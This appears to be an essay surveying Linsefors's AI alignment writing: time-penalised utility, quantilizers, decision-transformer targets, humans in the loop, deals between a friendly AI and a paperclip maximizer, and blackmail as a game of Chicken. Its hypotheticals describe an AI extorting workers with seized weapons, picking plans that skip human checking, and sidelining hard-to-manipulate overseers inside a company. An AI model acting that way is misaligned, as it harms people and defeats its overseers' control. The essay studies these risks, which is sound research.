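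The same commenter worried that an AI could build a powerful successor and then shut itself down almost immediately. Under Linsefors's formula, this would benefit the AI less than it seems, because *U* depends only on the state of the world at *T*, so nothing the successor does later counts. A later *T* gives the successor more time to work, but the AI is penalized for all the time until *T*. However, the successor may keep running after *T*, and without the bonus the AI has no reason to prevent that. The commenter proposed replacing the utility function with a reward for past achievements that ends at *T*, so that the AI has no incentive to keep control of the future.

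### Fast plans

The commenter who proposed the zero-output definition also doubted that an AI working as fast as possible is safe in any meaningful sense. Suppose *U* is 1 if a widget exists and 0 otherwise, and ordering the parts normally takes a few weeks. The AI could instead seize nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom to make everyone at the widget factory work without rest until they die. Or it could build self-replicating machines that make the widget sooner, ignoring that they are toxic and have no off switch.

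In a made-up example, the order takes three weeks (504 hours) and the threats take 48 hours. Without the penalty, both plans score 1. At λ = 0.001, the order scores 1 − 0.504 = 0.496 and the threats score 1 − 0.048 = 0.952, so the AI prefers the threats. If both plans are certain to work, it prefers the threats at any positive λ.

If the threats work 90% of the time and the order works 99% of the time, the order scores higher only when λ is below about 0.0002. At that value, the AI may run for up to 5,000 hours, or about 30 weeks. A low λ removes the AI's reason to hurry, but it also removes most of the limit on optimization.

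The bonus can change the AI's choice, since the threats probably leave a world that no human would call OK. But the bonus is a probability, so it adds at most 1 to a plan's score. At λ = 0.001, with both plans certain to work, the threats score 0.456 higher before the bonus is added, so the AI still prefers them unless they cut the chance of a good verdict by more than 45.6 percentage points. If the bonus is multiplied by 1,000, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make the AI reject the threats. But the AI would then work up to 1,000 extra hours to raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, and the ceiling on *T* rises to about 114 years. In this example, a bonus large enough to prevent the threats removes almost all of the time limit.

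Penalizing the AI for using money, energy and materials as well as time would make some fast plans less attractive. Somebody would then have to decide which resources count and how heavily to penalize each, which is the problem that made Linsefors give up on impact measures.

### Asking for less

Another commenter pointed out that the AI still searches all plans and all values of *T* for the best combination, so its internal optimization is not mild. Linsefors's clock runs during this search, so an embedded agent that treats its own thinking as a choice might stop early, although the commenter noted that it isn't clear how much control such an agent has over its search. Even an agent with full control could compare a huge number of plans in an hour on a fast computer.

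A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by utility and picks at random from the top few percent, rather than searching for the best plan. The base distribution could be the things a person might do in the same situation. If the quantilizer uses the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance there has at most a one-in-10,000 chance when the quantilizer chooses. This guarantee is weaker if disasters are more likely in the base distribution.

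In the early 2020s, Linsefors discussed a similar idea with Jobst Heitzig, a researcher interested in AI that does not maximize. She described shifting or truncating the training distribution to favor actions with higher reward. Her example was a decision transformer, a network that learns from records of past behaviour and predicts which actions go with a given reward. One such system played many different games, and its designers might not have known what a good reward was in each. They had the system predict the reward and shifted its predictions upwards.

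Heitzig objected that a quantilizer may still choose a near-optimal action, though only with a small probability. He thought a decision transformer, perhaps combined with a language model, could instead be told to make tea of a certain quantity and quality, within a certain time and with a certain probability. It would then try to meet those targets without aiming for more tea, better tea or greater certainty. The stated probability matters because an AI that maximized its chance of making exactly one cup might keep checking the cup forever.

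Unlike the time penalty, Heitzig's request does not favor speed beyond the stated limit. However, the user must know what a reasonable result is. The request also depends on the training records, because a decision transformer given a moderate target score behaves much as past players did when they got that score. If they got it by cheating, the system may cheat too, and if few of them got it, the system has few examples to learn from.

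Mild optimization has received less attention as the fear of AIs following instructions too literally has faded. *Foom & Doom 2*, published in 2025, recalls that this fear was a mainstay of alignment discussions in the 2010s. Researchers who work on large language models now often dismiss or even mock it. They have some reason to, since current models usually understand what someone means by "a cup of tea". The post still expects such failures to return with a different kind of AI, because programmers write reinforcement learning reward functions in code, which contains no common sense. Linsefors's proposal was meant for that kind of AI, which pursues an explicit goal as hard as it can.

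### Agency, inner goals and general intelligence

Linsefors herself came to doubt that training would produce such an AI. In notes from the early 2020s, she began with the concept of agency. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function is contrived enough. For example, a machine that only waves its arm perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to waving and 0 to everything else, but you have to know what the machine will do before you can write that function. Linsefors thought the concept of agency was useful only where it helps predict something, such as that a system will pursue its goals consistently or acquire resources useful for many of them.

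*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses a similar standard. We treat a rat that presses a bar for food as an agent because its parts seem to work together towards one outcome, which lets us predict its behavior, even in cases we haven't seen. For example, the rat should stop pawing if we take away the bar.

In another of the notes, Linsefors distinguished the training process from the system it produces. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, has a coherent goal by default, which is to reduce the error its designers specified. She expected the resulting network to have only heuristics and partial goals that don't fit together well, much as humans do. She did not expect runaway self-improvement, because the network would lack a coherent goal to drive it and gradient descent does no planning.

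If she is right, the time penalty becomes harder to use. Engineers could train a network with *U*(*T*) − *λT* as its reward, but it might only learn habits that make it finish quickly, without weighing the benefit of another hour against the penalty. The ceiling on *T* would then no longer be guaranteed, because it holds only for an AI that actually maximizes the formula. The worry about an endless search for the best plan would also weaken, for the same reason.

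In one of several "hot takes", Linsefors also wrote that general intelligence is not very efficient, so training won't favor it while other options are available. Nicholas Kees Dupuis replied that it is very efficient, because a general system can reuse what it has learned across tasks. She agreed that a general system eventually needs less machinery if the tasks are varied enough, but maintained that it could never compete on speed. She added that humans have some general intelligence and mostly don't use it. She had been arguing against the claim that general intelligence is the best way to solve almost any task. She still thought this claim was wrong, but said she hadn't yet worked out the correct view.

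Both can be right. Suppose each task needs its own specialized system, which takes 10 units of resources to build, while a general system takes 100 units plus 1 for each task. The general system takes fewer resources in total from the twelfth task onwards, but it may still be slower at every task.

Readers of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer about a single network trained on many kinds of task, had a similar dispute. One saw an argument for a future of many separate AI services. Another replied that the old problems with learning several tasks at once had largely disappeared even in such a small model, and that this was strong evidence for single general systems.

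The second reader turned out to be closer to the truth. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that write software, prove theorems and do office work, so developers have found that the benefits of generality well outweigh its drawbacks. Linsefors's point about speed has held up better. Chess engines still beat general models with far less computation, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word they produce.

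### Humans in the loop

In a note from about 2023, Linsefors wrote that she suspected, with low confidence, that nobody can build an aligned autonomous AI. The best we can do may be a hybrid system with humans in the loop. She thought such a system could eventually give us everything we want, but would be much slower and less intelligent than an AI without humans. It could compete only if nobody built the unsafe kind, so she concluded that AI governance is necessary.

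The time penalty would work against a system in which a person checks the AI's plans. If checking a plan takes ten hours, then at λ = 0.01 per hour the wait lowers the AI's score by 0.1, a tenth of the range of *U* in the first example. The AI therefore scores higher with a plan that nobody has to check.

Keeping humans in the loop also helps only if the AI cannot choose which humans. In a comment posted by September 2026, Linsefors considered an AI working inside a company too large for any one person to oversee. She thought the company's size might even help the AI, which could sideline the harder-to-manipulate people without anyone noticing.

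Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks people can build safe, aligned AI but won't do so without regulation. Linsefors has suggested a fund or organization to help people sue OpenAI over hacking by its models, and other leading labs if their models do something similar. She asked whether anyone would run it or pay for it.

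## Deals and threats between agents

In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a short post from 29 November 2017, Linsefors asked whether an AI should cooperate with another AI that nobody ever switched on. The post has 20 comments on GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

In a thought experiment by Linsefors, a mad computer scientist named Alice has solved the alignment problem. She has two files on her computer, each the seed of a superintelligent AI. One AI is aligned with human values, and the other is a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. They make decisions in exactly the same way and differ only in their goals. Alice flips a coin, gets heads and starts the friendly AI, which learns about the flip and the other file some years later. Linsefors asked whether the friendly AI should now cooperate with the paperclip maximizer,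 and what the various decision theories imply, but she gave no answer in her post.

A CDT agent refuses because nothing it does can affect a program that never ran. An EDT agent also refuses, at least if the coin was an ordinary one. Its generosity would be good evidence that the maximizer would have been generous too, but it already knows that the coin landed heads, so it gains nothing from what the maximizer would have done after tails. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before the flip, when Alice might have started either AI. It cooperates if both sides could expect to gain from a deal at that point.

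One commenter called the puzzle a reformulation of counterfactual mugging, which the blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) describes. God flips a coin and, on heads, asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads, and his predictions are always right. Being someone who pays is worth almost $500,000 before the flip, but once the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $5. Linsefors's version has no perfect predictor to enforce the bargain, and the two branches belong to agents with different goals, who have to agree on terms.

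### The terms of a deal

The LessWrong user cousin_it answered that of course the friendly AI should cooperate, provided each AI knows the other's source code. In their example, whichever AI ends up running gives humanity 40% of the universe and turns the other 60% into paperclips.

Without a deal, each side has an even chance of getting everything or nothing. The maximizer values every paperclip equally, so it prefers a certain 60% of the universe to a 50% chance of all of it. Humans probably gain less from each extra galaxy than from the one before. If humanity's utility is the square root of its share, its expected utility is 0.5 without a deal and √0.4, or about 0.63, with a deal that gives it the other 40%.

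On these assumptions, both sides benefit from any deal that gives humanity a share between 25% and 50%. More generally, if the friendly AI's chance of running is *p*, both sides benefit when humanity's share is between *p*² and *p*. If humanity's utility were proportional to its share, no such deal could benefit both.

cousin_it left out the haggling and assumed that both AIs know of a single best deal. One standard bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, would give humanity about 37%, but the AIs would have to settle on the same rule without ever meeting.

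Another commenter imagined a much smaller deal, in which the friendly AI would build vaults of paperclips wherever it had spare aluminium, and the maximizer would preserve cities of humans among its mountains of paperclips. The last row of the table uses invented numbers for such a deal.

| Deal | Humanity's expected utility | Maximizer's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Humanity gets 40% whichever AI runs | 0.63 | 0.60 |
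| Friendly AI gives up 2%, or maximizer gives up 1% | 0.545 | 0.505 |

Neither AI can watch the other keep its side of the bargain, so cousin_it proposed that they rely on a proof. Let S be the statement "the friendly AI complies if and only if the maximizer complies." Each AI searches for a proof of S for up to a million steps. It complies if it finds one and keeps everything if it doesn't.

Both programs run the same test, so either both comply or neither does. This is a short proof of S, so both searches succeed and both AIs comply. Suppose someone rewrites the maximizer to always keep everything. If the friendly AI found a proof of S, it would comply and the maximizer wouldn't, so S would be false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so the friendly AI finds no proof and keeps everything too.

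cousin_it based the argument on a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem is really needed if each AI looks for a proof that the *other* will comply, which seems circular. It says that if you can prove "this statement is true if it is provable," you can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both AIs comply. If it were provable, each would learn that the other complies and would comply too, making the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both comply.

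In practice, knowing the other side's code may be the hardest part. The friendly AI will have had years to rewrite itself by the time it hears about the flip, so the maximizer would have to work out from Alice's file what the AI's later version would do.

### Worlds that never happened

Some readers doubted that the friendly AI should care about the other branch. One said that an AI that values only its own universe has no reason to waste half of it on paperclips. This objection is strong if the coin was ordinary, since the paperclips then help no human who exists. It is weaker if the flip was a quantum event and both branches are real, because people would then be living in the maximizer's cities. An EDT agent that cared about those people might keep the deal, because its own compliance is evidence that the maximizer also complies.

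Alice could have avoided the question by writing the deal into both files before the flip, when it improved both sides' prospects. UDT tells the friendly AI to act as if she had. But it is unclear how far back an updateless agent should go. Suppose Alice had used the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, starting the friendly AI if the digit was even. The deal looks good only to someone who hasn't calculated the digit, and a superintelligence could do that almost immediately, so it might never have been in doubt about which AI would run.

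Another reader objected that risk aversion is a mistake, so humans should make themselves risk-neutral, which would remove their reason to trade. cousin_it replied that "risk-averse" here meant only that each extra unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. For example, if a loaf of bread and a circus ticket each cost a dollar and you will starve without the bread, you should prefer a certain dollar to a 60% chance of two. You would refuse to become risk-neutral about money, since that might lead you to starve.

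The reader accepted this. Some risk aversion is inconsistent, as another commenter explained, but the deal needs only the consistent kind. For example, someone might prefer a certain €100 to a 99% chance of €105, but also prefer a 66% chance of €105 to a 67% chance of €100. These preferences are inconsistent because, if €100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first requires €105 to have a utility below 1.011 and the second requires one above 1.015.

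Another critic rejected expected utility for one-time decisions, which resembles Linsefors's view that probability needs repetition. cousin_it replied that the standard theorem behind expected utility covers single decisions and subjective probabilities. That is correct, but the theorem assumes that preferences over gambles follow certain rules, which the critic could reject.

### Blackmail as a game of Chicken

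The commenter who mentioned counterfactual mugging thought the problem would become more complicated if the AI in the other branch tried blackmail. Linsefors discussed blackmail in *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, which GreaterWrong (2019) dates to 22 March 2019. She argued that blackmail is essentially a game of Chicken, and that people who think the Prisoner's Dilemma is a useful model for AI should study Chicken too. Any agent that can spend its own resources to hurt another has an opportunity to blackmail it, and will be tempted to if it thinks it can win.

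In both games, each of two players either cooperates or defects. They rank the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** only I defect; we both cooperate; we both defect; only I cooperate.
- **Chicken:** only I defect; we both cooperate; only I cooperate; we both defect.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, I do better by defecting, whatever you do. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If you are certain to drive straight on, I do better by swerving.

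The table compares Linsefors's example payoffs for Chicken and blackmail. In blackmail, the victim cooperates by paying up, and the blackmailer cooperates by not making a threat. Each cell lists the victim's payoff first, then the blackmailer's.

| Victim | Blackmailer | Chicken | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −2, +1 | −2, +1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | +1, −2 | 0, 0 |
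| Defects | Defects | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

Either side can win by precommitment, which means binding itself in advance to a course of action that the other side must take as given. If the blackmailer is bound to make the threat and carry it out if she refuses, the victim loses 2 by paying and 10 by refusing, so she pays. If the victim is already bound to refuse, the blackmailer gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 10 by making the threat, so he leaves her alone.

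Linsefors pointed out that every rational agent knows this, so it might be rational to commit to defecting in all such games. But if two agents with that commitment meet, each loses 10.

A LessWrong user later illustrated the problem with a story about a newly elected mayor who has dark secrets. Hypnosis in the story is unbreakable, and the mayor livestreams a session that makes it impossible to give in to blackmail, so would-be blackmailers give up. Soon every new mayor does the same. The local crime boss responds by sending the next mayor a video on election night of himself being hypnotized to blackmail the mayor regardless. The new mayor then does better by skipping the hypnosis and paying.

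Committing first may not help if the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each program's code determines how it will respond to the other's commitments, no matter when it learns of them. If each runs the other before deciding, neither finishes.

Blackmail matches Chicken only roughly, because the third row of the table differs. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins something, but a victim who would have refused gains nothing when no threat comes, since she commits only to avoid a loss. Only the blackmailer stands to gain, so a world without threats is easier to maintain than one in which nobody drives straight.

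### Sequence and credibility

One critic objected that real blackmail happens in stages, which makes it closer to poker with several rounds of betting. The blackmailer learns a secret and can publish it, bury it or threaten to publish it. The victim can then make an offer, and the blackmailer can take the money and publish anyway. Linsefors replied that simultaneous and sequential games are a false dichotomy. If both players use UDT, each chooses a complete policy for every possible situation, so every game is a simultaneous choice between policies.

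Her answer deals with the order of moves, but the table then needs a row for every relevant policy, including one where the blackmailer makes the threat but does nothing if the victim refuses. If bluffing carries no penalty, it earns him 1 when she pays and 0 when she refuses, whereas with a real threat he gains 1 or loses 10. Bluffing is never worse, so a victim who expects him to choose freely at each stage will ignore the threat. Leaving this policy out of the table, as Linsefors does, amounts to assuming that he can bind himself.

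Another commenter similarly objected that a threat is not credible if carrying it out would greatly harm the blackmailer. Linsefors agreed that such a threat isn't credible in the game-theory sense, but said that people can still make threats that others believe, and that this is what matters. The commenter answered that nobody would believe a driver who threatened to crash the car unless a passenger paid him a dollar.

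Ellsberg described a similar game before Linsefors did, in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture. In his game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. He observed that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener must make it plausible enough to work. In Linsefors's example, the victim loses 10 if she refuses and the blackmailer follows through, and always loses 2 if she pays. She should therefore pay if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 20%, so a threat can work even if she thinks it is probably a bluff.

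In another reply, Linsefors blamed the credibility problem on CDT, which she thought classical game theory assumes. CDT agents predictably break commitments once keeping them has no further benefit. She cited Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. A CDT agent would not pay once safe, so the driver leaves him in the desert. Linsefors concluded that CDT isn't always rational, because "Rationality is winning after all." In her blackmail example, though, the ability to keep commitments helps the blackmailer as much as the victim.

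The critic who compared blackmail to poker also noted that demands recur. A blackmailer can use the same secret again, the payment may become material for blackmail, and paying shows others that the victim is a good target. If paying each demand loses the victim 2 and refusing loses them 10 once, a victim who expects more than five demands should refuse the first, even without having precommitted to refuse. Another commenter suggested paying in regular instalments, each buying silence until the next.

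### Where a trade becomes a threat

Linsefors had excluded cases from blackmail if the threatener would benefit from the act itself. She said that asking for compensation to refrain from something that helps you and hurts someone else is more like a trade than blackmail. A reader asked about an act from which one person gains 1 and the other loses 100, and said that if the first person demands 90 to refrain, that sounds a lot like blackmail.

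Linsefors split the demand into a trade and a threat. By default, the first person would take the action and gain 1, so any payment between 1 and 100 leaves both better off. Once they have a deal, the first person can threaten to call it off unless he gets more, which is blackmail. For example, if they would otherwise settle on 50, walking away costs him 49, so the demand for 90 is a costly threat. She later said that the two parts need not happen in sequence, and that any trade contains an element of Chicken because each side can threaten to walk away.

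This seems right, but it makes the boundary depend on which price counts as the default. The deal between the two AIs has the same problem. With square-root utility, the maximizer could insist on 74% of the universe for paperclips, and the friendly AI could insist on 49% for humanity. Each demand leaves the other side slightly better off than no deal, but if both AIs insist, their proofs fail and both lose the gains from trade.

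### Refusing some of the time

Linsefors didn't know what to do about blackmail but suggested studying iterated Chicken, in which the same players meet repeatedly. Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, had argued that agents who simulate each other are in effect playing a repeated game. Linsefors asked readers what the winning strategy would be and said she might run a tournament, but she does not appear to have done so. The organizer of an earlier LessWrong contest, *New Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken Tournament*, expected Chicken to give bullies more scope, but cancelled both events because each drew fewer than eight entries.

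A commenter doubted that results from repeated play would apply to agents who model each other's strategy for a single game. Retaliation is also harder in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of Linsefors's examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose opponent always defects gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so the player immediately gains 1 point by retaliating. In Linsefors's Chicken example, a player whose opponent always drives straight gets −2 by swerving and −10 by driving straight, so the player loses 8 points with each retaliation.

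Fortunately, she doesn't need to punish him every time. As an illustration that is not in Linsefors's post, suppose a victim refuses with probability *q* and the blackmailer always carries out his threat. He expects

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*

His average gain from a threat is negative if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If she refuses 10% of the time, he loses 0.1 per threat on average. She loses 2.8 on average, compared with 2 if she always pays and 10 if she always refuses.

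The threshold depends on how much the blackmailer loses by carrying out the threat. If he lost only 0.1, she would have to refuse more than 91% of the time. If he lost nothing, even certain refusal would only make him indifferent. Linsefors set this last case aside because she expected it to be rare.

Mikhail Samin later developed this approach in *How to Give in to Threats* (2024), which is listed on LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page. His rule is to work out a fair outcome, then accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough that the other player would have done better by being fair. He took this rule from a story by Yudkowsky about children dividing sweets. In one example, a player proposes how to split $10, and both players get nothing if the other refuses. If you think $5 each is fair and the proposer offers you $4, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6.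 The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5.

Samin also applied the rule to Chicken. In a crash, each driver loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Samin takes 2 each as the fair result, which is their average payoff if they toss a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver commits to going straight, you swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. You expect to lose about 4, far less than the 100 you would lose by never swerving. Samin's rule gives the same 1/11 threshold for Linsefors's blackmail payoffs if the fair outcome is no threat.

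The rule makes a clash between two committed players much less likely, but someone still has to decide what is fair. If the players disagree, they will sometimes both lose, though less often than if they always refused unfair offers. In another LessWrong discussion, a critic of this kind of policy asked why the other player should accept your idea of fairness instead of punishing you for not sharing theirs. A defender replied that if you always swerve for someone who is committed to going straight, the other player's best response is to commit to going straight and advertise it. This is a good reason to adopt the policy before meeting someone who can predict you. The policy helps less against a blackmailer who cannot predict you or doesn't believe you, because he will make the threat anyway.
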